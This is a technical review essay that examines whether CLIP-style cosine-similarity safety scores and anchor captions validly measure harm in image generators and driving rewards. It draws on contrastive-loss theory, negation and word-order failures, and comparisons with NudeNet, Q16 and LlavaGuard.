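All three unsafe anchors in Kumar and colleagues' safety direction are sexual, although they present the direction as encoding safety in general. Violence is mentioned only in the safe anchors, as something the picture doesn't contain. Hate, harassment, self-harm and illegal activity could affect the score only through general words such as "safe" and "appropriate". The trained generator produced fewer flagged pictures in all seven categories, but this doesn't prove that the score covers them. Training could make a generator's pictures milder overall even if the reward doesn't distinguish a picture of bullying from a harmless one.

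The clearest examples of captions unrelated to harm are in the longer list of safe anchors, which includes "a well-lit photo", "a sharp, clear picture" and "a crisp product photo on a neutral background". These phrases may lower the score of a dark, blurred photograph even though it is harmless. When Kumar and colleagues trained a generator with a more varied set of anchors written by ChatGPT, its accuracy on a test of composing objects fell from the original generator's 42.1 percent to 10.8 percent. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but one plausible explanation is that the reward favours generic, pleasant photographs.

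The encoder can also introduce content unrelated to harm, even when the captions seem clean. In *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) subtracted the embedding of "a person" from that of "a person wearing clothes", which should leave a direction that represents only clothing. Moving prompts along this direction changed nudity, but it also changed other features, so the new pictures differed considerably from the originals. They altered a generator's input rather than computing a reward, but SafeDiffusion-R1 obtains its safety direction by the same kind of subtraction.

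Driving captions have similar problems. VLM-RL's danger sentence, "two cars have collided with each other on the road", omits pedestrians, cyclists and cars that run off the road. It also describes a crash that has already happened, so a warning based on it would come too late. The safe sentence, "the road is clear with no car accidents", also reflects how much traffic there is, even though a full motorway can be orderly and an empty road can be icy.

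Adding captions for the missing harms covers more categories, but each category then counts for less in the average. Suppose a sexual picture has a similarity of 0.30 to sexual captions and 0.15 to all others, while a harmless picture has 0.15 to every caption. If all the danger captions are sexual, the two pictures' averages differ by 0.15. If the danger captions cover all seven categories equally, the sexual picture's average is (0.30 + 6 × 0.15)/7, or about 0.17, and the difference is only about 0.02. A developer could keep the full difference by using the highest category average instead of the overall one, but SafeDiffusion-R1 and the driving margins use plain averages.

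### Disagreement between taxonomies and policies

Even a caption set that covered all seven I2P categories would omit much of what companies now prohibit. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived 14 categories by comparing the policies of seven image platforms and technology companies. These include logos, copyrighted characters and political figures, none of which has a category in I2P. Zhang and colleagues explain that copyright violations create legal liabilities for companies and that political content provokes public controversy. Companies therefore prohibit some pictures that may not hurt anyone who sees them.

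*T2ISafety* (2025), another test for image generators, adds privacy and fairness. Its fairness test uses prompts such as "a person who is attractive" and compares the proportions of men and women in the resulting pictures. A score for a single picture cannot measure this harm, because each picture may be unobjectionable even when the proportions are unfair. Taxonomies also classify the same harm differently. Humiliation has its own category in *T2ISafety*, but the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) lists it as a search term for violence.

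Researchers who use the same detector can also disagree about what to count. Schramowski and colleagues used NudeNet, a program that finds exposed body parts, but counted only genitalia as inappropriate. Kumar and colleagues' nudity total includes feet, bellies and armpits, which account for 342 of the 646 detections for the original generator.

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies. Each pair was a harmful image and a version edited to remove the harmful part. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from 0 percent under the most permissive policy to 59 percent under the strictest, which prohibited even a couple's embrace. An AI model wrote the policies, and some were deliberately counterintuitive, so this range probably exaggerates the disagreement between real platforms, but it does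 show that an image's safety label depends on the policy as well as the image.

Song and colleagues based their 28 policies on more realistic settings, such as family protection, medical education and journalism. Of their 265 images, 262 were acceptable under some combinations of policies and prohibited under others. They chose images near the boundaries between policies, so this proportion does not apply to ordinary images.

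Their main measure gives credit only when a model judges the same image correctly under both a policy that allows it and a policy that blocks it. A score that depends only on the image would lead to the same verdict under both policies, so it would get zero. Among models that can read the policy, the best existing one, Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 50.6 out of 100, and a model that Song and colleagues trained for the task scored 72.1.

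A developer could write new captions for each policy, but exceptions are hard to express by adding and subtracting similarities. If a policy allows nudity in medical pictures, the developer might add "a medical photograph" to the safe captions. That caption would then tend to raise the score of any picture with medical features, even if it contains no nudity. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling their images in two steps. AI models first record facts, such as exposed body parts or a medical setting, and a written rule for each policy then determines the label.

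### Harm from combinations

A picture and its text can be harmful together even when each is harmless alone. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, built a test called MuPHI from 1,630 pictures with overlaid text. One harmless example has the words "lunch break" over a picture of a person eating with chopsticks. With the words "strange food tastes", such a picture becomes a slur on East Asian people. In an older collection, Hateful Memes, a joke about a truck that "comes with a dishwasher" is harmless with one picture but insults women with another.

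AI models often miss when a change of text makes the same picture harmful or harmless. Saha and colleagues showed models 457 pairs, each with one picture shown once with harmful text and once with harmless text. No open model judged both versions correctly more than 35 percent of the time. The models usually described the picture and the words accurately but failed to connect them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on a smaller test, where it recognised 43 of 48 harmless examples and 35 of 48 harmful ones.

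An image encoder receives words that are part of the picture, but not a caption that someone posts beside it. When a reward scores a newly generated picture, that caption doesn't exist yet, so no choice of safe and unsafe descriptions can account for it.

Pictures that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested this by joining sets of such pictures into single images. Four commercial moderation services detected only 10 to 30 percent of the harmful combinations, while the best general-purpose model detected 71 percent. The meaning of a request can also depend on the picture that comes with it. In *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), an AI judge rated the safety of requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and the same request scored 1.7 points lower on average with a risky picture than with a safe one.

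Even when the harm is visible, it may lie in a small detail. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) reversed images' safety labels by editing only the feature that mattered to a safety policy, such as an insulting gesture or a symbol. Captions that describe the general scene would fit both versions equally well.

### Four difficult cases

A picture of a breast examination may be acceptable in a medical course but prohibited in a children's app. It could also harm the patient if she is recognisable and did not agree to its publication. Captions about nudity cover the reason for prohibiting the picture in the app, but they can't establish whether the patient consented.

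One policy in the supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* allows factual news reports that show the aftermath of a conflict but prohibits montages of real torture set to music. A single frame could appear in both, so a caption about blood would not distinguish the report from the montage. A list with only sexual anchors would not cover the injuries at all.

Schramowski and colleagues found that the weakest setting of their method could remove nudity from clearly pornographic pictures but leave it in oil paintings. They point out that an adult artist may find this acceptable, but it would be a problem for a child. Whether the score should penalise a classical nude therefore depends on the audience.

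If someone posts a picture of a person eating with chopsticks and writes a slur beside it, the picture would probably score as safe against captions that describe visible harm. That score would be correct for the picture alone, but it would be wrong to treat the whole post as safe, because the slur makes it hateful.

### The case for narrow scores

A score doesn't have to cover every kind of harm to be useful. The sexual anchors of SafeDiffusion-R1 may be a reasonable basis for measuring sexual content, and supporting that narrower interpretation would not require evidence about bullying or copyright. *ForceForget*, the classifier-based method, has this narrower scope and is described as a way to remove sexual content. A developer can also reasonably argue that an image generator is not responsible for every caption someone might later add to its pictures.

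A narrow score works best with a policy that has no exceptions. For example, a strict family policy prohibits exposed nudity in medical pictures and oil paintings as well as in pornography. A moderator can apply that rule with almost no information beyond the picture itself, although the encoder still has to recognise nudity reliably.

A score's name matters because users rely on it to decide what other protection they need. Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses their method to state which content it suppresses. A developer of a children's drawing app who knows that a score covers only nudity can add separate checks for violence and bullying, but may not think to add them if it is called a safety score. A developer of a driving system needs to know whether a "danger" score covers pedestrians or only resemblance to a crash between two cars.

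## What cosine similarity in a joint embedding space tells us

Even a set of captions that covers danger well can give a poor score if an image's similarity to a caption depends on something other than the caption's meaning. CLIP's training loss shows what similarity should measure in the ideal case. Tests on trained encoders show where the encoders' similarities depart from that ideal, and where the ideal is the wrong thing to measure.

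### The contrastive loss and its ideal solution

In a batch of N pairs, let **x**ᵢ be the embedding of image i and **t**ᵢ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1. CLIP's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{t}_i/\tau}}\right]$$

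The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image i, out of the N captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption i. The temperature τ is also learned, and *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that its final value in CLIP was 1/100.

To find the ideal solution, imagine someone who knows exactly how often every image and caption occur on the web, alone and together. This person sees an image I and N captions, one of which belongs to it while the others are random. Before looking at the image, each caption is equally likely to be the right one. By Bayes' rule, the image then favours each caption T in proportion to p(T|I)/p(T), which is how often the caption accompanies this image relative to how often it occurs at all. The best possible probability for caption k is therefore

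$$\frac{p(T_k\mid I)/p(T_k)}{\sum_j p(T_j\mid I)/p(T_j)}$$

A logarithmic loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. So e to the power **x** · **t**/τ has to be proportional to p(T|I)/p(T), which is the same as p(I,T)/(p(I)p(T)). The first half of the loss allows a different factor of proportionality for each image, and the second half allows a different one for each caption. Only a single constant satisfies both:

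$$\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(I,T)}{p(I)\,p(T)}+c$$

*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to analyse CLIP. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance.

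Suppose that out of a million captioned web images, 1,000 show a wrecked car and 2,000 have the word "dangerous" in their caption. By chance, about two images would have both. If 40 do, the ratio of observed to chance frequency is 20, and its natural logarithm is 3.0. With a temperature of 1/100, the cosine similarity is then only 0.03 higher than for a combination that occurs at the chance rate. Small differences in similarity can therefore correspond to large differences in frequency.

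### Captions as evidence of danger

In the ideal case, then, similarity to "dangerous" measures how people caption pictures. Captions often reflect real danger, because people describe burning buildings as dangerous. But people write captions to inform, sell or amuse, and they leave out much of what a safety engineer would care about. A photograph of a shark in an aquarium may well have "dangerous" in its caption, while the caption for a driver's view of a wet motorway at high speed may give only the name of the road.

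The prompt margin has the same basis. For one safe caption S and one danger caption D, subtracting the two similarities removes the constant:

$$\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(S\mid I)}{p(S)}-\log\frac{p(D\mid I)}{p(D)}$$

A margin of 0.02 means the image raises the frequency of the safe caption 7.4 times as much as that of the danger caption. This ratio concerns only captions, so a developer needs separate evidence to infer the risk of a crash from it.

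Real encoders only approximate the ideal. Uesaka and colleagues note that training may not find the best solution, and that encoders that map each input to a single point may be unable to represent it. For example, such an encoder gives "a photo of dogs" and "a photo of poodles" one point each, although the first caption fits far more images. The formula also applies only to images and texts like those in the training data. Few web pages are likely to have paired a frame from a racing simulator with the caption "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", so the score for that pair depends on how the encoder generalises from other pictures and sentences.

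Anything that helps to match pictures with captions can also become part of the similarity. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) analyses the weights of a CLIP-style image encoder and finds directions that correspond to colours, textures, backgrounds and locations. One direction matches phrases such as "late december" and "barren trees in winter". Cosine similarity adds up the agreement along all such directions. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024), the word embeddings for "ultraviolet" and "light" have a similarity of 0.485, of which 0.296 comes from one direction related to the spectrum. Two images can therefore have the same similarity to a danger caption for different reasons.

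### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

A more basic objection is that the cosine may not be meaningful. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple recommender models, in which the dot product of a user's embedding and a film's embedding predicts the user's interest in the film. If we multiply the first entry of every user embedding by 4 and divide the first entry of every film embedding by 4, the dot products stay the same, but the cosines change because the lengths of the embeddings change.

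For example, suppose a user has the embedding (1, 2), film A has (4, 1) and film B has (1, 3). The rescaling changes these to (4, 2), (1, 1) and (0.25, 3).

| Pair | Predicted interest, before and after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and film A | 6 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| User and film B | 7 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Film A and film B | Not a prediction | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The model's predictions of interest are identical in both versions, but film B has the higher cosine in the first and film A in the second. The data give no reason to prefer either version.

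Whether the embeddings can be freely rescaled depends on how the model is trained. One common method penalises large values only in the product of the two sets of embeddings, which rescaling leaves unchanged. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues could choose a scaling that gave every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Another method penalises each set separately, which fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique, but whether these are the best measure of similarity is still an open question. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, the choice of scaling greatly changed which items appeared similar.

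CLIP avoids this problem. It scales every embedding to length 1 before computing the loss, so training adjusts the cosine directly. Stretching one entry of the image embeddings and scaling them back to length 1 would change the model's predictions and usually raise the loss. Rotating all the embeddings together would change neither the predictions nor the cosines. Steck and colleagues recommend training on cosine similarity as a remedy. They also expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because training constrains different layers in different ways, but their paper analyses and tests only linear models.

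Part of the warning still applies to safety scores. CLIP's loss only compares images with texts. SafeDiffusion-R1 classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe by comparing its embedding with a direction computed from other texts, so this step relies on similarities between texts, which contrastive training shapes only indirectly. The constant c is also arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the loss unchanged. Developers therefore have to set a threshold, such as the 0.23 that Carvajal Reyes and colleagues used, separately for each encoder.

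### When cosine is a reliable comparison

Even when cosines are well defined, another formula might compare embeddings better. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 ways of comparing embeddings on 19 text encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. The datasets included human similarity ratings and paraphrase labels. Parupudi measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the labels.

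How much the best alternative improved the correlation depended on how evenly the embeddings were spread. The average improvement was 0.001 on ten encoders with well-spread embeddings and 0.055 on nine encoders where a few directions held much of the variation. GPT-2, an older language model, was the extreme case. One entry accounted for 41 percent of the variation in its embeddings, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

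Parupudi then removed the ten dominant directions from the crowded encoders. Cosine's average correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the alternatives' advantage shrank by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10 percent, which is good evidence that the crowding caused the problem.

Most of the encoders trained for comparison by cosine produced well-spread embeddings, which is encouraging for CLIP. But the study included no CLIP-style encoder, and E5-Mistral's embeddings were crowded despite such training. A developer can measure the spread directly, and should do so on the images the reward will score. Frames from one racetrack are much more alike than random web pictures, so their embeddings may be crowded even if the encoder's embeddings are well spread overall. Replacing cosine similarity with another measure wouldn't fix an encoder that has learned the wrong associations.

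### The gap between images and texts

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions and found a distance of 0.82 between the centre of the images and the centre of the texts. All embeddings have length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart.

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training. A network with random weights already maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two networks with different random weights produce different cones. Contrastive training then keeps the cones apart. Other researchers attribute the gap to mismatched training pairs, captions that describe only part of an image, or the temperature. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) proves that, with enough pairs, a gap must arise whenever every real pair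 has a positive similarity and every wrong pair a negative one. Better training alone may therefore not remove it.

Newer encoders can have a narrower or wider gap than CLIP. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 for OpenCLIP, an open-source version of it, 1.04 for Google's SigLIP and 1.05 for its successor SigLIP2, all measured on a standard set of captioned photographs. The gap limits how similar images can be, on average, to their own captions. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between an image and a text equals 2 − 2**x** · **t**, and its average over matching pairs can't be smaller than the squared distance between the centres. The average similarity is therefore at most 0.66 in CLIP and 0.45 in SigLIP2, so a score of 0.4 would mean different things in the two models.

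The gap can also shift a prompt margin. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that between 94.4 and 99.9 percent of the squared distance between the two centres lies along a single direction. Captions differ slightly in their position along this direction, which adds a fixed amount to each caption's score. Suppose images have an average position of 0.40, the safe captions −0.38 and the danger captions −0.42. This direction alone contributes 0.40 × (−0.38 + 0.42) = 0.016 to the margin of an average image, whatever it shows. In Tetteh and Fleming's formula, a margin of 0.016 gives a confidence value of 0.66.

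A margin of zero is therefore not a natural boundary between safe and dangerous. This matters for VLM-RL, which gives the maximum reward to every value from zero upwards. It matters less for SafeDiffusion-R1, whose training only compares pictures made for the same prompt, because an equal shift in their scores doesn't change their order.

Removing the shift doesn't always help. When Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average image position along this direction, 27 percent of classifications changed and accuracy fell from 60.7 to 58.7 percent. Accuracy rose by about 2.5 points when they subtracted the full average image position from the images and the full average text position from the texts. Dhimoïla and colleagues closed the gap without harming performance by removing features that occur only in images or only in texts. Developers who try such corrections have to check each one against labelled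 images.

### Word order and relations

Danger often depends on who is doing what to whom. "The cyclist is behind the lorry" and "the lorry is behind the cyclist" contain the same words but describe different risks. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether encoders can tell such sentences apart. Each question showed a picture with two captions, one correct and one with two parts swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would therefore get 50 percent of the questions right on average.

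CLIP chose correctly 56 percent of the time for spatial relations, 61 percent for verbs and 62 percent for attributes, such as which of two objects was open and which was crouched. BLIP, another model from that period, reached 88 percent on attributes but only 66 percent on spatial relations.

An encoder can do well in contrastive training without learning these distinctions. A batch seldom contains both a caption and its reversal, so identifying the objects present is usually enough to find the right match. Yuksekgonul and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the words of captions in standard search tests, where most models did nearly as well as before. Adding swapped captions to the training data as wrong answers improved the results considerably. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates the weakness in comparisons between images and texts,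 the kind a reward uses.

In a driving reward, the prompt "two cars have collided with each other on the road" may therefore work largely as a list of the concepts "cars", "collision" and "road". An ordinary traffic jam has cars and a road, so it matches two of the three.

### Words written in the picture

CLIP also responds to text inside an image. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found many individual units in its image encoder that respond both to an object and to its written name. When they placed the word "iPod" over a picture of a meerkat eight times, CLIP classified it as an iPod with a probability of 95.5 percent and as a meerkat with 0.2 percent. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP classified a dog covered in dollar signs as a piggy bank and that handwritten labels often made it misclassify objects.

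The training loss helps explain this, since words in a web picture often reappear in its caption. Some ability to read is useful for judging harm, because the harm in a hateful meme may be entirely in the words. But a sign that reads "drive safely" could also raise a similarity-based safety score, and a billboard for an accident lawyer could lower it. These experiments used the original CLIP models from 2021, so a developer with a newer encoder would have to repeat them.

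### Negation

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built a test called NegBench with about 79,000 examples. In one part, the model chooses the right description of an image from four options. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82 percent of the time when the correct description named objects in the picture, but 3 percent of the time when it described an absence, such as "this image does not include a cat".

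Guessing would have given 25 percent, so CLIP was making a systematic error. Models often chose a sentence that denied an object in the image, such as "this image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog. The word "dog" raised the similarity, and "not" did little to lower it. Alhamoud and colleagues also embedded 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each of several objects. The two groups overlapped in CLIP's embedding space, while a text-only encoder separated them clearly.

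A CLIP-style model with 632 million parameters handled negation no better than one with 86 million, and neither SigLIP nor Apple's AIMV2, which use newer training methods, outperformed the original CLIP. The cause is probably the training captions. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a figure that at most 0.7 percent of them contain negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that those that do often don't match their images.

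Training on millions of artificial captions with negation raised CLIP's accuracy on another set of these questions from 39 to 54 percent, still far from reliable. An earlier model trained specifically for negation placed all negated captions close together, regardless of which object they negated. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) report in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that CLIP-style models still typically fail at negation. They argue that common search tests can't show whether a model has understood a negation. But they found a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation and used it to improve the model's behaviour without retraining.

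### Anchors such as "an image with no nudity"

Two of the five safe anchors in SafeDiffusion-R1's compact list are phrased as negations: "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". If the encoder largely ignores the negation, both are closer to descriptions of unsafe pictures.

To illustrate the possible effect, suppose that a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to any anchor that names its content and 0.15 to every other anchor. Suppose also that the negated anchors count as 0.15 if the encoder handles negation correctly. The table shows the margin, the average similarity to the five safe anchors minus the average to the three unsafe ones.

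| Picture | Negation works | Negation has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0 |
| Nude | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Gory | 0 | +0.06 |

For nudity, the failure weakens the score, but sexual pictures still count as less safe than harmless ones because the unsafe anchors name sexual content directly. For gore, the failure would in the worst case reverse the score. Only the safe anchors mention gore, so a gory picture would count as safer than a harmless one. The trained generator produced fewer pictures flagged as violent, which suggests that the full reversal did not occur, but doesn't show whether the negated anchors helped or hindered.

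NegBench doesn't settle the question either, because it covers everyday objects, scenes and medical findings rather than nudity. Even an encoder that has learned perfectly how the web uses negation could embed "no nudity" close to revealing pictures. The phrase is more likely to accompany a film still or a swimwear photograph, where a viewer might have expected nudity, than a picture of a mountain.

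A developer could test this directly with just three sets of labelled pictures, showing nudes, clothed people and landscapes. Using the same encoder as the reward, the developer would compare each set's similarity to "an image with nudity" and "an image with no nudity". Researchers have tried negated captions on driving frames in a similar way. If the nudes scored higher than the landscapes on the second caption, the anchor would be working against its purpose.

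Developers can also avoid the problem by describing what a safe picture contains, for example "a person wearing a winter coat". That is harder for a general safety score, because safe pictures have little in common except the absence of harmful content. It is easier in driving, where VLM-RL's safe sentence, "the road is clear with no car accidents", could end after "clear".

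## Convergent validity: agreement with other measures of harm

An encoder that handles negation and word order badly may still give scores that agree with better measures of harm. A researcher can test this by comparing its scores with a nudity detector's output or with people's judgements of the same pictures. How much agreement proves depends on how different the two measures are. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske designed their multitrait-multimethod matrix to take this into account.

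### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one scale. Both are agreement between two measurements of the same trait, using very similar methods for reliability and very different methods for validity. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix shows the correlation between every pair of measures and requires at least two traits and two methods.

Suppose that the traits are nudity and violence, and that a researcher measures both in several hundred pictures. One method is a CLIP score, the similarity to captions about nudity or about violence. The other is a panel of human raters. The correlations in this table are invented:

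| | CLIP, nudity | CLIP, violence | Raters, nudity | Raters, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, nudity | 1.00 | | | |
| CLIP, violence | 0.55 | 1.00 | | |
| Raters, nudity | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0.90 | |
| Raters, violence | 0.15 | **0.40** | 0.10 | 0.81 |

The diagonal shows the reliabilities, which are 1.00 for a frozen encoder and lower for the raters because two panels would not agree perfectly.

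The correlations in bold are between measurements of the same trait by two different methods, and they have to be high. Each should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (0.30 and 0.15), because those pairs share neither trait nor method. Each should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method (0.55 for CLIP and 0.10 for the raters). The traits should also be related in much the same way whichever method measures them.

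The nudity score barely passes the comparisons, with 0.60 against 0.55. The violence score fails because it correlates more strongly with CLIP's nudity score (0.55) than with human ratings of violence (0.40), although 0.40 might look like moderate support on its own. The raters found the two traits almost unrelated in these pictures, so most of the 0.55 must be shared-method variance, which comes from using CLIP to measure both traits. Perhaps both sets of captions match any picture of a person better than a picture of a landscape. The researcher could not have detected the shared-method variance with only one trait or one method.

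Disagreement among the raters explains little of the failure. Random error in two measures limits their correlation to the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for violence is √(1.00 × 0.81) = 0.90. Correcting for this error raises the observed correlation from 0.40 to only 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44.

### NudeNet and Q16

Kumar and colleagues evaluated SafeDiffusion-R1, their generator trained with a steered similarity reward, using two automatic instruments. One of these, NudeNet, detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence value, and they counted the detections above 0.6. NudeNet was trained on labelled pictures of bodies and doesn't compare pictures with captions, so its method is very different from embedding similarity.

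Q16 is a classifier for inappropriate pictures in general, named after question 16 of a questionnaire for people who document datasets. That question describes inappropriate content in the same terms as I2P. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) explains that Q16 is CLIP with specially tuned prompts. Developers normally write prompts in words, but for Q16, training adjusted the numbers that represent the prompts until CLIP's similarities matched human judgements as closely as possible.

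The judgements came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, which contains 2,941 pictures rated by 2,716 people. Schramowski and colleagues treated the 962 pictures with an average moral rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and the 712 with a rating above 3.5 as counterexamples. The best CLIP model correctly classified 96.3 percent of the pictures held out from the tuning. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet reached at most 85.0 percent, while CLIP's own version of ResNet-50 reached 90.6 percent. Training on web captions therefore seems to give an encoder information about what people find morally bad that training on object labels doesn't.

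This is good evidence for similarity scores, but the test was easier than a safety reward's task. It left out the 1,267 pictures with neutral ratings (43 percent of the collection), which are presumably the hardest to classify. Its prompts also came from human ratings, whereas SafeDiffusion-R1 uses anchor phrases written by its developers.

Q16's agreement with SafeDiffusion-R1 is also limited evidence of validity, because both rate a picture by how similar its embedding is to embeddings on the text side. SafeDiffusion-R1 uses a different encoder, HPSv2, so their mistakes won't all be the same. But both encoders learned from web captions, and if CLIP-style encoders in general overrate pleasant, well-lit photographs, the reward will encourage such pictures and Q16 will then rate them as safe. On Campbell and Fiske's scale, SafeDiffusion-R1's agreement with Q16 is therefore closer to reliability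 than its agreement with NudeNet or human raters would be.

### Two rankings of SafeDiffusion-R1

Kumar and colleagues used the I2P prompts to compare the original generator with their main model and with a variant that has unsafe anchors but replaces the safe ones with a nearly empty text.

| Measure | Original generator | Main model | Unsafe anchors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, all detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
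| NudeNet, breasts, buttocks and genitals | 304 | 4 | 3 |
| Q16, inappropriate pictures | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| Q16, sexual prompts only | 60.2% | 11.60% | 27.18% |

The variant is the safest model by NudeNet's total, but the main model is the safest by Q16. The paper's abstract reports the main model's reduction in inappropriate content "to 18.07%" alongside the variant's reduction to 15 nudity detections, as if one model had achieved both.

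The NudeNet results favor the variant less than the totals suggest. Feet, bellies and armpits account for 27 of the main model's 31 detections and 12 of the variant's 15. For the body parts that most policies are concerned with, the main model has 4 detections and the variant has 3, which is no real difference.

The main model's advantage over the variant is much larger on Q16. One plausible explanation is that the variant's pictures really are worse in ways that NudeNet can't detect. Kumar and colleagues take this view and conclude that a reward without safe anchors is too restrictive and harms safety more broadly. For prompts about harassment and illegal activity, Q16 flagged slightly more of the variant's pictures than of the original generator's.

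The alternative explanation is shared-method variance. The main model's reward favoured pictures similar to phrases such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and Q16 learned its prompts partly from pictures that people rated as morally good. A picture might become more similar to both without becoming less harmful. The variant had no safe anchors, so it would gain less from any such bias.

The results don't show which explanation is right, because NudeNet and Q16 differ in both trait and method. NudeNet measures nudity by detecting body parts, and Q16 measures general inappropriateness by embedding similarity. The traits are closer on the sexual prompts, and the main model still does better on Q16 there, but Q16 may flag those pictures for reasons other than nudity. A CLIP-based score for nudity alone and a measure of general inappropriateness that doesn't use CLIP would fill the gaps in the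 matrix.

The fall in NudeNet's count from 304 to 4 is the most convincing result, because a similarity-based reward almost eliminated the nudity that a different kind of instrument could detect. The main model's accuracy at composing objects also rose from 42.1 to 47.8 percent, which suggests that the count did not fall because the model had stopped producing recognisable pictures, a failure that occurred with another reward Kumar and colleagues tried. These results support the narrow claim that raising the reward removes nudity. They are weaker evidence that the reward ranks individual pictures correctly, because the counts are totals for whole generators. A reward that scored many pictures wrongly could still reduce the total if its errors were random and training averaged them out.

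### LlavaGuard as an outside check

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem of circular evaluation in *ShieldCLIP* and added an external measure. ShieldCLIP is a retrained version of CLIP, not a reward. Its training moves the embeddings of unsafe texts and images towards those of safe counterparts and leaves safe embeddings unchanged. An image generator that uses ShieldCLIP's text encoder therefore receives a milder version of an unsafe prompt.

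To train ShieldCLIP, Poppi and colleagues labelled a generated picture unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. Testing with the same two programs might then reward ShieldCLIP for learning their errors, so the team also checked all the test pictures with LlavaGuard, which wasn't used in the labelling or training. LlavaGuard is a language model that takes images as input and applies a written safety policy. It isn't wholly independent of CLIP, because models in the LLaVA family process images through a CLIP-style encoder, but it classifies them in a different way.

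On I2P, ShieldCLIP reduced the share of harmful pictures from 38.1 to 3.5 percent according to NudeNet and Q16, and from 24.8 to 1.8 percent according to LlavaGuard. The two evaluations also produced the same ranking of all seven versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, from the unmodified generator to ShieldCLIP, and the same ranking of five versions of a newer generator, Stable Diffusion XL. ShieldCLIP is therefore unlikely to have learned only how to pass the checks of the programs that labelled its data.

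The evaluations no longer agree when we compare kinds of harm. The table shows the share of pictures from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 that each evaluation classified as harmful, by prompt category.

| Prompt category | NudeNet and Q16 | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 50.8% | 28.0% |
| Violence | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| Hate | 40.5% | 16.1% |
| Self-harm | 40.0% | 19.7% |
| Illegal activity | 36.7% | 15.2% |
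| Harassment | 32.4% | 16.6% |
| Sexual | 24.1% | 44.7% |

Sexual prompts produced the fewest harmful pictures according to NudeNet and Q16 and the most according to LlavaGuard. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is 0.04 across prompt categories, but 1 across the seven versions of the generator. A method that makes every picture milder will score better on almost any instrument, even if the instruments measure different kinds of harm, so agreement about which version is safest is weak evidence that two instruments measure the same thing.

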